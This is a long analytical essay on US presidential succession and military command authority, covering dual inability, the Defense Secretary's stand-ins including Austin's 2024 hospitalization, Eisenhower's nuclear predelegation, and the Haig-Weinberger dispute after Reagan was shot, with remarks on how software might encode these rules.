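The rule does not apply evenly. A secretary of state who recovers from an injury cannot bump a secretary of agriculture who is already acting. Under the statute's wording, a new Speaker also cannot bump a president pro tempore who is already acting, and who serves until the end of the term unless a president or vice president recovers or qualifies. The text does not support Neale's broader summary, in which anyone higher in the line can displace anyone acting under the law.

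The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* (2009) shows how bumping might play out. The commission, a private body of former officials and scholars, imagined an airliner hitting the Capitol during the president's annual address. The secretary of agriculture, who had stayed away as a precaution, hesitates for more than an hour and takes the oath at 11 p.m. At noon the next day the injured Speaker, pulled from the rubble, resigns his seat and replaces the secretary. Two days later the president wakes and takes his powers back, but then he collapses again. Neither the secretary nor the Speaker can return, because both have given up the posts that put them in line.

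The commission found a harder case, in which the secretary of state was alive and well the whole time but out of contact. The protection against bumping applies when a higher-ranking secretary recovers from a disability or becomes able to qualify, and neither description fits her very well. She could argue that she had been the rightful acting president from the start, and that the secretary of agriculture never was.

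Bumping also lets the House remove an acting president by electing a Speaker. In the commission's story five members are fit to attend, and under a House rule that many scholars think dubious, three of them could form a quorum and choose the person who takes over the presidency. Cinquegrana (2022), in *The Bumping Provisions of the Presidential Succession Act of 1947*, warned of the provision's dangers on policy and constitutional grounds. The constitutional difficulty seems serious, because the chosen officer is supposed to act "until the Disability be removed, or a President shall be elected", and the election of a new Speaker meets neither condition. President Harry Truman's argument for the 1947 act, that elected people should come before appointed ones, offers some defence of bumping, since the new Speaker would at least be an elected member of Congress.

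### Acting secretaries

If an attack kills most of the Cabinet, deputies take charge of the departments within hours. It is unclear whether they also join the line of succession. The statute covers "officers appointed, by and with the advice and consent of the Senate", and a deputy whom the Senate confirmed as deputy fits those words. But Congress listed the offices by title, such as "Secretary of State", and a deputy running the State Department does not hold that title.

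The Continuity of Government Commission reported that many scholars think acting secretaries are in the line of succession, though this is significantly disputed. If they are, an undersecretary temporarily running the State Department would outrank a confirmed secretary of the treasury. The commission wanted Congress to remove acting secretaries from the line. In 2012, a Fordham law clinic suggested that Congress either remove them or place them after all the confirmed secretaries, and in 2017 a second clinic preferred removal.

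The answer may differ from the one for signing a Section 4 declaration, because the two texts use different words. A program with a single entry for "head of department" could get one of these questions wrong.

### Noon on 20 January

"Failure to qualify" matters mostly on inauguration day. The outgoing president cannot stay on past noon, even if no successor is ready. Under Section 3 of the Twentieth Amendment, the vice president-elect becomes president if the president-elect has died. If the country has not chosen a president in time, or the president-elect has not qualified, the vice president-elect acts as president until a president qualifies. The Speaker acts as president only if there is no qualified vice president-elect either, and only until a president or vice president qualifies.

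By then the Speaker, if the House has managed to elect one, belongs to the new House that convened on 3 January. Few cabinet secretaries may be left further down the list, because outgoing secretaries usually resign before the new president's nominees take office. Both the Continuity of Government Commission and the 2017 Fordham clinic proposed that the two administrations get some of the new secretaries confirmed before the ceremony.

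These rules work when everybody agrees that nobody has won, but they help much less when two candidates each claim victory and take the oath at noon. The statute does not assign anyone to decide whether a person has qualified. Each candidate would claim to have qualified, and the Speaker might insist that neither had. Congress normally prevents this by counting the electoral votes earlier in January, so the dispute would have to survive that count or stop it. If it did, the armed forces would have one undisputed commander until noon and possibly three claimants afterward.

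### When nobody can declare the president unable

Dual inability means that the president and vice president are both alive but unable to serve. The statute lists inability as a reason to turn to the line of succession, but as Brownell points out, Congress didn't specify who decides that both are unable, or how. Sections 3 and 4 of the 25th Amendment cannot settle this, because both depend on an able vice president.

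In *Presidential Succession and Inability* (2011), Feerick identified the same defect and pointed out that it also arises when there is no vice president. *Ensuring the Stability of Presidential Succession in the Modern Era* (2012), by the Fordham Law School Clinic on Presidential Succession, also dealt with a vice president who is disabled while the president is healthy. In that case the president cannot nominate a replacement, because the office is not vacant, and if the president then dies, the disabled vice president automatically becomes president.

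The vice presidency has often been vacant. Feerick and Rogan count 18 vice presidents who left before their terms ended. Seven died, two resigned and nine became president. The office was empty for 37 years and nine months in all, about a sixth of the country's history up to 2019. Since 1967 presidents have been able to fill a vacancy, but only if they are well enough to nominate someone. According to the Heritage Foundation, an acting president who took over because both the president and vice president were unable to serve could not nominate a vice president.

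In the two major cases of presidential disability, the vice president was able to serve, but nobody took over. While Garfield lay dying in 1881, no one was in line behind Vice President Arthur, because the new House had not yet met to choose a Speaker and party strife had stopped the Senate from choosing a president pro tempore. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke in the autumn of 1919, hardly anyone but his wife, his secretary and his doctor saw him for most of the rest of his term, which ended in March 1921. People urged Vice President Thomas Marshall to take charge, but he refused.

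Before 1967 some lawyers, including three attorneys general, thought that the next in line could decide alone when to take power. Arthur and Marshall never tried to. Brownell takes this as a sign that the theory lacked acceptance. They may also have feared looking like usurpers, and a Speaker from the opposing party would have more reason to fear that.

### One night, four claimants

Suppose an attack at 9 p.m. kills the president and leaves the vice president unconscious in hospital. The Speaker was near the explosion and nobody can find her. The president pro tempore and the secretary of state are safe in different cities.

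If the president dies while the vice president is unconscious, the vice president becomes president under Section 1 of the 25th Amendment. The vice presidency is then vacant, so nobody can use Section 4 to declare the new president unable to serve. He plainly cannot command the armed forces, so the statutory line of succession should apply, but no official has the authority to determine that it does.

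| Claimant | Argument | What nobody has authority to certify |
|---|---|---|
| The vice president, now president | He has held the office since 9 p.m. | Whether he is unable, and later whether he has recovered |
| The Speaker | She is first in line, and nobody has shown that she is dead or disabled | Whether she is alive and able, and how long to wait for her |
| The president pro tempore | A Speaker who does not appear has failed to qualify | Whether being missing counts as failing to qualify |
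| The secretary of state | Legislators are not officers, so the line starts with the Cabinet | Whether Congress could put legislators on the list |

At ten o'clock the president pro tempore resigns from the Senate, takes the oath and orders a retaliatory strike. At eleven the secretary of state, whose lawyers agree with the Amars, also takes the oath and orders the forces to hold their fire. Videos of the oaths prove that each official claims the powers of the presidency, but not that either has them.

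The president pro tempore has the best claim that night, because someone must act and the statute puts him next. At six in the morning, rescuers find the Speaker in a sealed basement, conscious and barely hurt. If her absance was a failure to qualify, the president pro tempore began validly and she cannot displace him. If it was not, there was a Speaker all along and he was never acting president. He had already left the Senate, so on that view a private citizen gave the strike order. At seven the vice president wakes and asks for a briefing. An acting president who serves because of someone else's inability must stop when that inability ends, and again no one is assigned to confirm that it has ended.

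A search program would also need a rule for officials who are missing. If the programmer treats a missing Speaker as no Speaker, the program selects the president pro tempore immediately, but if she counts as present until someone proves otherwise, the program may wait for her indefinitely. The statute does not clearly support either choice.

### What reformers propose

Presidents and vice presidents could sign letters in advance to prepare for a disability. Dwight Eisenhower made a written agreement with Richard Nixon in 1958, and Lyndon Johnson, who had no vice president after John F. Kennedy's murder, made one with Speaker John McCormack. In 2001, Dick Cheney wrote a letter of resignation for his lawyer to keep, so that if Cheney became disabled, George W. Bush could use it to create a vacancy and fill it. The 2012 Fordham clinic recommended that presidents and vice presidents each define,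 on taking office, what would make them unable to serve, and set out a process for deciding when that had happened.

The objection is that a letter may have no legal force. Nixon thought his agreement with Eisenhower bound them only morally, and McCormack called his own "outside the law". Brownell accepts that a letter written expressly to carry out the succession statute might be defensible, much as an agency can issue regulations under a law. He doubts that a secret letter would persuade the public, or that courts would give weight to a practice Congress knew nothing about. In the example, a letter from the vice president might have established his inability by half past nine, but it would not have helped anyone find the Speaker.

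In 1982 Reagan's White House counsel's office drafted a plan for the Speaker and the Cabinet to jointly determine that the president and vice president were both unable to serve, and to notify congressional leaders. The George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations kept this approach. Sharing the decision protects the Speaker from being accused of seizing power. But the plans gave the president no way to appeal, and their drafters admitted that they could offer no guidance "with any legal certainty". The White House Transition Project's *Planning for Presidential Continuity* (2020) found mistaken legal interpretations in the plans that have become public from those three administrations, and recommended a review.

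Brownell proposes a procedure for an emergency that arrives before Congress has fixed the law. The Speaker, the president pro tempore and a majority of the Cabinet would together declare the dual inability and publish a legal opinion. The Speaker would resign from Congress and begin acting as president, and the group would ask Congress to approve what it had done. Thomas Jefferson similarly committed the country to buying Louisiana in 1803 and sought approval afterwards. Brownell calls the position "legally defensible but far from unassailable", and thinks it the least bad choice.

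Approval after the fact suits a land purchase better than a war. If Congress refused or could not meet, commanders would learn weeks later that the orders they had carried out rested on a doubtful claim. The plan also requires the Speaker, or whoever is next in line, to be present. On the night of the attack, the survivors would first have to agree that the Speaker could not serve.

It would be better to pass a statute in advance. The 2017 Fordham clinic proposed that the next official in line after the vice president, acting with the Cabinet, should be able to declare a dual inability. Feerick (2016), in *Presidential inability*, cites a similar American Bar Association recommendation from before the 25th Amendment, which would have let the "person next in line of succession" join a majority of the Cabinet in declaring the president unable. Feerick thinks Congress can close the gaps without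 amending the Constitution. That seems right, because Congress has express power over dual inability and general power to pass laws that carry out the government's other powers.

Congress would have to act before the emergency. A bill that no president is able to sign takes ten days to become law, not counting Sundays, so Brownell puts the shortest possible gap at eleven days, even if both houses voted immediately. Impeachment would take longer and would permanently remove two people for being ill.

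The main objection to the Fordham statute is that it would let the next in line, perhaps a Speaker from the other party, help decide on her own promotion. Requiring a Cabinet majority is a check on that, but a weak one if few secretaries are alive. The 2012 clinic addressed the objection by proposing to run the line only through the Cabinet in cases of inability, and to let a secretary act without resigning. That would avoid the officer dispute and make a handover of a few hours practical. It would also give the decision to people the president had appointed, who may be slow to declare him unable. Congress would still have to set how long to wait for someone who is missing before moving down the line, and who announces that the time is up.

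## Command below the president: the Secretary of Defense and his stand-ins

The Secretary of Defense is directly below the president in the chain of command, and a separate set of rules determines who replaces him. These rules leave fewer gaps than the rules for presidential succession, but they can transfer authority without anyone noticing.

### From the president to the commander

Under section 162 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the chain of command runs from the president to the Secretary of Defense, then to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters that directs American forces in a region or for a specific function. The president can change this chain, because it applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", and the section prescribes no form for such a direction. A program that stored the chain as three fixed entries would become wrong if a president changed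 the chain.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer, is not in the chain of command. The president may have orders sent through him, and the secretary may ask him to oversee the combatant commands, but under section 163 that oversight gives him no command authority. A lawful order can therefore arrive from the chairman's staff even though the chairman has no authority to issue it. Software that treated the sender of a message as the source of the order would wrongly attribute command authority to the chairman.

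The Pentagon used to call the top of the chain of command the National Command Authority, meaning the president and the Secretary of Defense, or their lawful successors. The term makes the two sound more equal than they are. Under section 164, a combatant commander commands forces "as directed by the Secretary and approved by the President", which seems to leave the secretary no power to start a mission without the president's approval. The term also covers two offices with separate orders of succession, which a reader could easily mistake for a single list.

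The line of succession determines who holds the president's powers, while section 162 sets the chain of command from the president to the forces. The Secretary of Defense is sixth in line for the presidency, counting the vice president, but directly below the president in the chain of command. The vice president, the Speaker and the secretary of state are all ahead of him in the line of succession, but none of them can give orders to the forces unless acting as president.

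"Third in command" can mean either of two officials. The Speaker of the House is next after the vice president to take over the president's powers. The Secretary of Defense is the next official in the military chain of command, whether the president or vice president is in charge, but he is not next in line to take charge himself. This distinction was at the centre of the quarrel between Alexander Haig and Caspar Weinberger on the day Reagan was shot in 1981.

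If the line of succession ever reached the Secretary of Defense, he would leave the department when he took the presidential oath, and his deputy would take over the secretary's powers at the same moment.

### Who stands in for the secretary

If the secretary dies, resigns or is "otherwise unable" to do the job, the deputy secretary takes over all the secretary's powers under 10 U.S.C. § 132(b). The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, describes this authority as self-executing. Nobody has to sign a declaration or send a notice, whereas the vice president and Cabinet must do so under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. This makes the transfer quick, but there may be no document for an officer or a machine to check.

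The rule applies only to a deputy whom the Senate has confirmed in that post. Everyone else falls under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which lets the president set an order of succession. The current order appears to be Executive Order 13963, issued on 10 December 2020. The inspector general still treated it as in force in January 2025, and no replacement seems to have been published since. The order places the civilian heads of the military departments after the deputy, then the under secretary for policy, then 15 further groups of officials.

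This order is easier to turn into code than the presidential succession statute. Officials in the same group rank by date of appointment, and those appointed on the same date rank by who took the oath first. An official who is only acting in a listed post cannot move up because of it, whereas Congress left that question open for the presidency. But the ranking changes with every appointment, so a system would need current dates as well as titles. In January 2024, the Secretary of the Army came next after the deputy because she had been appointed before the other service secretaries.

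Presidents also rearrange the list. A 2005 executive order put three under secretaries ahead of the heads of the military departments, and Barack Obama reversed this in 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The 2020 order also lets the president depart from the list, within the limits of the law, when naming an acting secretary. An automated system using an outdated list could identify the wrong person with no sign of error.

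The deputy's second source of power is delegation, which is easy to confuse with the first. Secretaries routinely delegate to their deputies everything the law allows, so on an ordinary day the deputy can sign almost anything. But a secretary cannot delegate his functions in the chain of command. The deputy gets those only when the secretary is unable to perform them, so the validity of a deputy's order to a combatant commander can depend on the secretary's health.

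### Secretary Austin in hospital

Lloyd Austin, Biden's defense secretary, had surgery for prostate cancer under general anaesthetic on 22 December 2023. He told his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, only that he was taking the day off. His staff transferred "certain authorities" to her for 36 hours. She did not ask why, because such transfers usually meant the secretary would be out of secure contact.

On the evening of 1 January 2024, Austin was in severe pain, and an ambulance took him to Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington. One of his bodyguards told the DoD Office of Inspector General that he asked Austin about transferring authority and that Austin refused. Austin did not recall the conversation. Early the next afternoon, doctors moved him to intensive care, where his staff could not get a secure telephone to him. His doctor also advised transferring authority, because Austin was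 unlikely to be able to give his full attention to a military emergency.

At 2:16 p.m. an aide texted Hicks, who was on leave in Puerto Rico, that a transfer would take place. She replied "Ok" two minutes later, and the staff recorded the transfer as effective from 2:22. She had secure communications with her, and at 3:20, while walking down a street in San Juan, she dealt with a request her staff had sent five minutes earlier. Nobody told her until 1:56 p.m. on 4 January, almost two days after she had taken over, that Austin was in hospital.

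The White House found out the same afternoon, when Austin's chief of staff told the national security adviser and the president's chief of staff. Some of Austin's aides had assumed the White House already knew, because they believed someone had told its Medical Unit, but that information went no further. A 2021 presidential memorandum required a telephone call within minutes of a Cabinet member's "incapacitation" but did not define the word. For two days, Biden was wrong about who was directly below him in the chain of command. Austin took his powers back at 7 p.m. on 5 January, without consulting his doctors.

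The people involved also wrongly thought Hicks had received only certain operational powers, a category that includes air defence, missile defence and nuclear command. Legally, she was acting secretary, with every power of the office. Hicks told the inspector general that "no one had really put [it] together" during the December transfer, and the misunderstanding continued in January.

Even the time of the transfer is uncertain. Because § 132(b) requires no notice, Hicks's authority presumably began when Austin became unable to do his job. That may have been when doctors moved him to intensive care, which they had done by 1:54 p.m. The staff's records put the transfer at 2:22, and the email announcing it went out at 2:38. If Austin lost his authority when he was moved, an automated system that relied on the email would have continued to recognise it for at least 44 minutes afterwards.

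Doctors sedated Austin for procedures on 6 and 8 January and advised him to avoid anything that needed unimpaired mental ability for 24 hours afterwards. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone considered another transfer and took no position on whether one was required. If Austin was legally unable to perform his duties during those hours, Hicks was acting secretary again, but this time nobody had notified her.

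A transfer can thus be valid even when the people involved do not know the reason for it. Hicks could use Austin's powers without knowing his diagnosis, and a force taking orders from her would not have needed to know it either. But the transfer was valid because Austin was unable to perform his duties, so anyone who did not know that could not check whether Hicks was entitled to his powers or predict how long she would have them.

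The Department of Defense's *Unclassified Summary of 30-Day Review* (2024) found no ill intent. Austin's aides had followed their usual practice, and medical privacy law had limited what the doctors could tell them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions* (2025) found no damage to operations but concluded that the episode had unnecessarily increased risks to command and control. The Pentagon issued a directive on such transfers in May 2024. In the inspector general's view, the directive still does not adequately define "medically incapacitated", and it leaves the secretary mostly free to decide when he is fit to return. During the episode, one of Austin's aides had complained that the government needed notification criteria that were "directive not descriptive", and a programmer would ask for something similar.

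### Schlesinger's instruction

In the last weeks of Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check unusual White House orders with him. On 25 August 1974, 16 days after Nixon resigned, the New York Times ran a front-page account of the Pentagon's "tight rein", according to a later TIME article. The journalist Seymour Hersh later quoted Schlesinger as saying he had "seen enough" and was not going to take risks with the country's future.

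Accounts differ on what Schlesinger ordered. In an article on Nixon's fall, Blaine Taylor quotes him as saying he told General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that every White House order "had to come to me directly, immediately upon receipt". Taylor dates this to July, not August. He presents a later remark by Brown as confirmation, but in it Brown said that the normal process already sent troop orders through a Pentagon command centre. A TIME account of Schlesinger's career gives a stronger version, in which the military was to disregard White House orders unless Schlesinger or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had cleared them.

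The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office credits Schlesinger with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders in his final days in office. A writer for the History News Network denies that Schlesinger thwarted any such orders, and complains that Schlesinger's obituaries relied on old headlines and his own recollections. Schlesinger probably took some precaution, since the story appeared within weeks and he stood by it. The exact terms of that precaution matter a great deal, but the evidence for them is poor.

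If Schlesinger only wanted to see every order immediately, he added little to a chain that already ran through his office. But if he told officers to ignore orders he had not cleared, he gave himself a veto over the president. Kissinger's share in that veto would have been even stranger, because the secretary of state has no place in the military chain of command. Nobody had found Nixon unable to serve, so he still held every power of command. Under such an instruction, though, his orders would have depended on a condition that appeared in no law. He may not have known about the condition, in which case he could hardly have revoked it.

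There is a decent case for Schlesinger's instruction. Section 4 takes time to invoke, and a president could order a catastrophe before the vice president and Cabinet acted. A brief check with the secretary does little harm when the president is well. But a less scrupulous secretary could use the same instruction to block a healthy president's orders, and officers would have no way to tell the two cases apart. A system programmed to follow the written chain of 1974 exactly would have left out Schlesinger's check. Whether that would have made the country safer depends on whether one trusted Nixon or Schlesinger more.

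### Authority given in advance

A president can also prepare for his absence by giving subordinates conditional authority while he is still in command. Dwight Eisenhower did this with nuclear weapons. He approved guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The recipients included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The National Security Archive (2001) also lists the Secretary of Defense, so he held conditional authority himself in addition to passing on the president's orders.

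A commander could act only when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or another person "empowered to act in his stead" (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*). The instructions also described the kinds of attack that could justify a nuclear response. According to Burr's (2001) introduction to the declassified text, these included submarine-launched missiles fired at the United States, a nuclear attack on the country, and a major assault on large American forces abroad, but not minor clashes. An assault on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a conventional invasion was overwhelming his troops.

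Eisenhower added limits on who could use the authority and for how long. A commander could use it only until he could reach the president or a stand-in. Eisenhower thought that letting a "local commander" decide would be "getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he wanted them to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* also records that commanders defending forces abroad could not violate agreements with the host countries.

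The hardest condition to verify was the attack itself. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. Yet the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* allowed a commander to assume an attack had taken place if he had tried all available means of communication and established that contact was impossible. A machine could easily test for a loss of contact, but it would also need some way to distinguish a destroyed capital from a failed network.

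Delegating authority in advance lets a force act without knowing who has succeeded the president, which makes it attractive for automated weapons that may lose contact with headquarters. But a commander who reached two people each claiming to be acting president would still have to decide which of them could end his temporary authority. Eisenhower also had the deputy defense secretary, Thomas Gates, meet the commanders to make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the written instructions, a precaution with no obvious equivalent for software.

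Eisenhower's successors had doubts but kept the arrangement. McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and said only the president should decide on a launch. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended updated instructions, and Lyndon Johnson approved a version that was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

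Later arrangements remain mostly secret. According to the National Security Archive, research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution indicates that the delegation continued at least through the late 1980s. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed.

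## 30 March 1981: Haig, Weinberger and the question of who was in control

On 30 March 1981, about ten weeks into his presidency, Ronald Reagan lay unconscious on an operating table and his vice president was on an aircraft without a secure telephone. Nobody had died and every office had a holder, so the case looked much easier than the attacks planners worry about. Even so, Secretary of State Alexander Haig and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger argued that afternoon about who was in charge, and neither had the law quite right.

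Richard Allen, the national security adviser, put his own tape recorder in plain view on the table of the White House Situation Room. In 2001 he published excerpts with commentary through the Hoover Institution. The full transcripts are rough and label many lines only "Voice", so it is often unclear who is speaking.

### The afternoon

John Hinckley shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel at about 2:30 p.m. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state and a former NATO commander, heard five minutes later that the shots had missed. He called James Baker, the White House chief of staff, who told him a bullet had hit Reagan and it looked serious. Haig writes in *Alexander Haig*, an extract from his memoirs, that Baker agreed he should go to the White House and told him, "You will be my point of contact." Baker and Edwin Meese, the president's counselor, went to the hospital.

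Vice President George H. W. Bush was flying from Dallas to Austin on an aircraft that could send secure written messages but had no secure voice link. Haig reached him on a bad line and shouted at him to turn around, but the aircraft had to refuel first.

Allen gathered Haig, Treasury Secretary Donald Regan, White House counsel Fred Fielding and several aides in the Situation Room. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, the attorney general, the transportation secretary and the director of the CIA joined them later. Meese called from the hospital at about 3:30. By Allen's account, Meese "reaffirmed" that the national command authority rested with Weinberger in Bush's absence, and gave Haig the job of calming other governments.

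As surgeons began to operate, the officials kept losing track of Reagan's condition. Haig began a remark about the president "as long as he is conscious and can function", and Allen pointed out that Reagan was not conscious. A little later Haig told David Gergen, a White House aide, that Reagan was not on the operating table. Gergen said he was. "So the . . . the helm is right here," Haig answered, and explained that this meant "right in this chair for now, constitutionally, until the vice president gets here".

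Soon after four o'clock, Larry Speakes, the deputy press secretary, was taking questions from reporters on television. A reporter asked who was running the government, and Speakes said he could not answer. Haig hurried up the stairs to the press room with Allen beside him. He was out of breath and shaking when he took over the lectern.

### What Haig claimed

A reporter asked who was making the decisions for the government. "Constitutionally, gentlemen, you have the President, the Vice President and the Secretary of State," Haig replied, "in that order." He said that Reagan would transfer the helm to Bush if he wanted to, and had not done that. "As of now, I am in control here, in the White House," Haig said, "pending return of the Vice President and in close touch with him." He added that he would consult Bush if anything arose. This is the wording Haig gives. Allen's version lacks the sentence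 "He has not done that", which was the soundest legal point in the answer.

Haig's statement was wrong as an account of presidential succession. Under the 1947 act, the Speaker, Thomas O'Neill, and the president pro tempore, Strom Thurmond, came before the secretary of state. The sequence he gave had been correct under the 1886 law, but the Constitution names nobody after the vice president. The line of succession also did not matter that afternoon, because Vice President Bush was in good health.

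Haig later wrote that he should have said "traditionally" or "administratively" instead of "constitutionally", and that he knew the rules by heart. That is believable, since he had worked in Richard Nixon's White House when first the vice president and then the president resigned. The tape also records him on the telephone later that day, protesting that he knew "the pecking order". But he had already said "constitutionally" about his own chair in the Situation Room, with no cameras on him, so the pressure of the press room cannot explain his choice of word.

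Haig probably didn't mean that he commanded the armed forces, a claim that would also have been wrong, since that chain of command bypasses the secretary of state. The tapes contain no sign that he tried to give the forces an order, and he complained downstairs that Weinberger had given one. Still, an officer watching television could have taken "in control" to include the military.

Haig defended his claim as meaning that he was managing the White House for a few hours as the senior Cabinet member present. Baker's instruction supports this reading, as do Haig's own qualifications about the place, the time and checking with Bush. However, the White House had given crisis management to Bush only days earlier, to Haig's great annoyance, and Allen thought that Meese and Baker, at the hospital, were really in charge. No statute assigns this kind of control, so Haig's claim was arguable, but it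 would not have affected who could order an attack.

Oral histories collected by ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections, show that Haig's colleagues were divided. Philip Hughes of Bush's staff recalled that the phrase convinced many people that Haig was intemperate and had vast ambitions. Samuel Gammon of the State Department thought that Haig was right to want to reassure the world but that the result "sounded like a putsch". John Kelly, also at State, was certain that Haig wasn't trying to usurp anyone's powers. Kelly said that he and others had asked the Situation Room to pass Haig a message suggesting that someone of stature go on television. That makes Haig's dash upstairs look less like a personal impulse, although Kelly's account of the day contains errors, such as placing Bush on a flight to Hawaii.

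Historians have done little to restore Haig's reputation. In *Policy Roundtable*, introducing a 2022 reassessment of him in the Texas National Security Review, McCormick and Evans write that he "mangled the order of succession" and call the gaffe "more ironic than Machiavellian". The contributors credit him with strong qualifications and a serious interest in negotiating with Moscow, but they do not try to rehabilitate him. That seems fair, because the charge that he tried to seize power is weak, but he did get the law wrong in front of the whole country.

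### The alert

The military argument concerned Defcon, a five-step scale on which a lower number means forces are more ready to fight. Most American forces were normally at five, and the Strategic Air Command's bombers were normally at four.

Weinberger wanted the bombers ready because nobody yet knew whether Hinckley had acted alone. He said he would tell the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General David Jones, to arrange a "standby alert". Haig asked whether this meant raising readiness, and Weinberger said no. Soon afterwards, Weinberger told the room that the alert had gone up from normal to standby. Haig then went upstairs and announced that there were "absolutely no alert measures that are necessary at this time".

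When Haig came back, Weinberger explained that bomber crews already on duty were moving from their quarters to their planes, which would save three and a half to four minutes. He also reported that the nearest Soviet submarine was about two minutes closer than usual. "I'm not a liar," Haig protested. "I said there had been no increased alert." Weinberger answered that he had not known Haig was going to make a statement.

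Each man had a reasonable definition of an alert. Weinberger thought of it as a formal status, so as long as the Defcon number stayed the same, he believed he had only made the crews able to respond faster. Haig cared about what the Soviet Union could see. He wrote in his memoirs that he feared Moscow would notice any change, raise its own readiness in reply, and perhaps conclude that Washington blamed it for the shooting. Weinberger answered on the tape that a rumour in the newspapers was a smaller risk than being unprepared.

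It is unclear exactly what Weinberger ordered. Allen asked whether the change was within Defcon five, and Weinberger said yes, although the bombers were normally at four. *March 30, 1981*, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's fuller transcript of the first tape, then records somebody suggesting that he had probably raised the strategic forces to four, and somebody else replying that they were already there. Later in the afternoon Weinberger said the measure kept crews in their alert quarters instead of merely on the base, and he did not mention moving them to their planes. Haig remembered an order sending pilots to their bases. Perhaps Weinberger changed the order during the afternoon, or perhaps he was unsure what Jones had done with it. A program that monitored only the Defcon number would have detected no change.

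Weinberger was directly below the president in the chain of command, so he probably needed no special authority to get crews ready, which is far short of ordering an attack. But he claimed broader authority when Haig asked why they were discussing whether to launch the airborne command post, a Boeing 747 equipped for running a war. Weinberger said that until Bush arrived "the command authority is what I have".

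"You'd better read the Constitution," Haig replied, laughing, and pointed out that they could reach the vice president whenever they wanted. Fielding remembered Haig turning to him for support and getting the answer, "No, Al, not right." (That exchange is not in the published excerpts, though Fielding said that the recorder missed some remarks.)

Neither man's argument works. Being able to reach Bush by telephone didn't help Haig, because no one had transferred the president's powers to Bush. Weinberger had his usual powers as secretary of defense, but Reagan's injury did not give him the president's.

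Weinberger was relying on Meese's telephone call, and accounts of it differ. In Allen's version, Meese told those in the room that the national command authority rested with Weinberger while Bush was away. In Haig's version, Weinberger reported that Meese had ranked him third, behind Reagan and Bush. Haig called this "quite true" on defence matters. But Bush had no place in the chain of command unless he was acting president. In any case, a presidential counselor has no legal power to allocate military command by telephone.

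Meese may have been describing an existing secret arrangement, since he "reaffirmed" Weinberger's position instead of announcing it. Such an arrangement is possible, because Dwight Eisenhower had given his defense secretary conditional authority over nuclear weapons. In the Miller Center's *Interview with Fred Fielding* (2019), recorded in 2004, Fielding confirmed "a big debate" about the national command authority but would not discuss it because it was still highly classified.

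Others in the room tried to reconcile the two claims. In the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 2)*, an unidentified speaker tells Weinberger that he has the command authority but that Haig has "the succession authority", which Haig did not in fact have. Someone else asks what the Constitution says "when the right man is not available to make a decision", but the transcript records no answer.

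### The letters nobody signed

Fielding's staff had been compiling a notebook, which he called the Doomsday Book, on how to use the 25th Amendment in an emergency. The checklist was ready, but he thought some of the form letters were not. His staff brought the papers to the Situation Room, where he told Haig that the president could "pass the baton temporarily" by transferring power to Bush in writing.

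That describes a letter under Section 3 of the amendment, which Reagan would have had to sign. He might have been able to sign one when he arrived at the hospital, awake and joking with doctors. Once he was under anaesthetic, only Section 4 could have transferred his powers. There were 13 executive departments in 1981, so a declaration needed Bush and seven department heads. According to Allen's list, five department heads were in the Situation Room. Others could have signed elsewhere, and the amendment does not clearly rule out a written message from Bush's aircraft.

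According to a well-known story, Richard Darman, a deputy presidential assistant, took the papers and locked them in a safe to end the discussion. Fielding told the Miller Center it "wasn't quite that way". As he remembered it, nobody in the room realised how badly hurt Reagan was. Yet by five o'clock they had heard that surgeons had opened Reagan's abdomen, failed to find the bullet and gone into his chest. They may have misjudged the danger to his life, but they knew he could not govern during the surgery.

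The tape supports at least part of the Darman story. Haig asks what happened to "the letter", and someone replies that Darman has it and will keep it. Another speaker says Baker wanted this. Later a speaker warns everyone not even to discuss a transfer of authority, because premature talk would set off press speculation and because it was "not what the powers that be want".

The papers therefore seem to have stayed unsigned mainly because Reagan's closest aides did not want a transfer. There were reasons to wait, since the president might be awake again within hours and the first use of Section 4 could have alarmed the country more than the operation did. But Baker, as chief of staff, had no vote under Section 4, and as far as the tapes show, the officials named in the amendment never formally considered the question.

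The State Department's preparations also left out a president who was alive but incapacitated. Gammon recalled that staff sent for the emergency manual, still called the Carter-Mondale Book, and found that it covered only a president's death. The next day he asked for a new version that would cover incapacity.

### The written rules at three moments

Anyone applying the public rules that day would have got the same answer each time.

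| Time | Facts | Who held the president's powers | What could have moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2:45 p.m. | Reagan is wounded but awake; Bush is in Texas | Reagan | A letter from Reagan under Section 3 |
| About 4:15 p.m. | Reagan is unconscious in surgery; Bush is still far from Washington | Reagan | A Section 4 declaration by Bush and seven department heads |
| About 7 p.m. | Bush has reached the White House; Reagan is still incapacitated | Reagan | The same declaration, or a Section 3 letter once Reagan could sign one |

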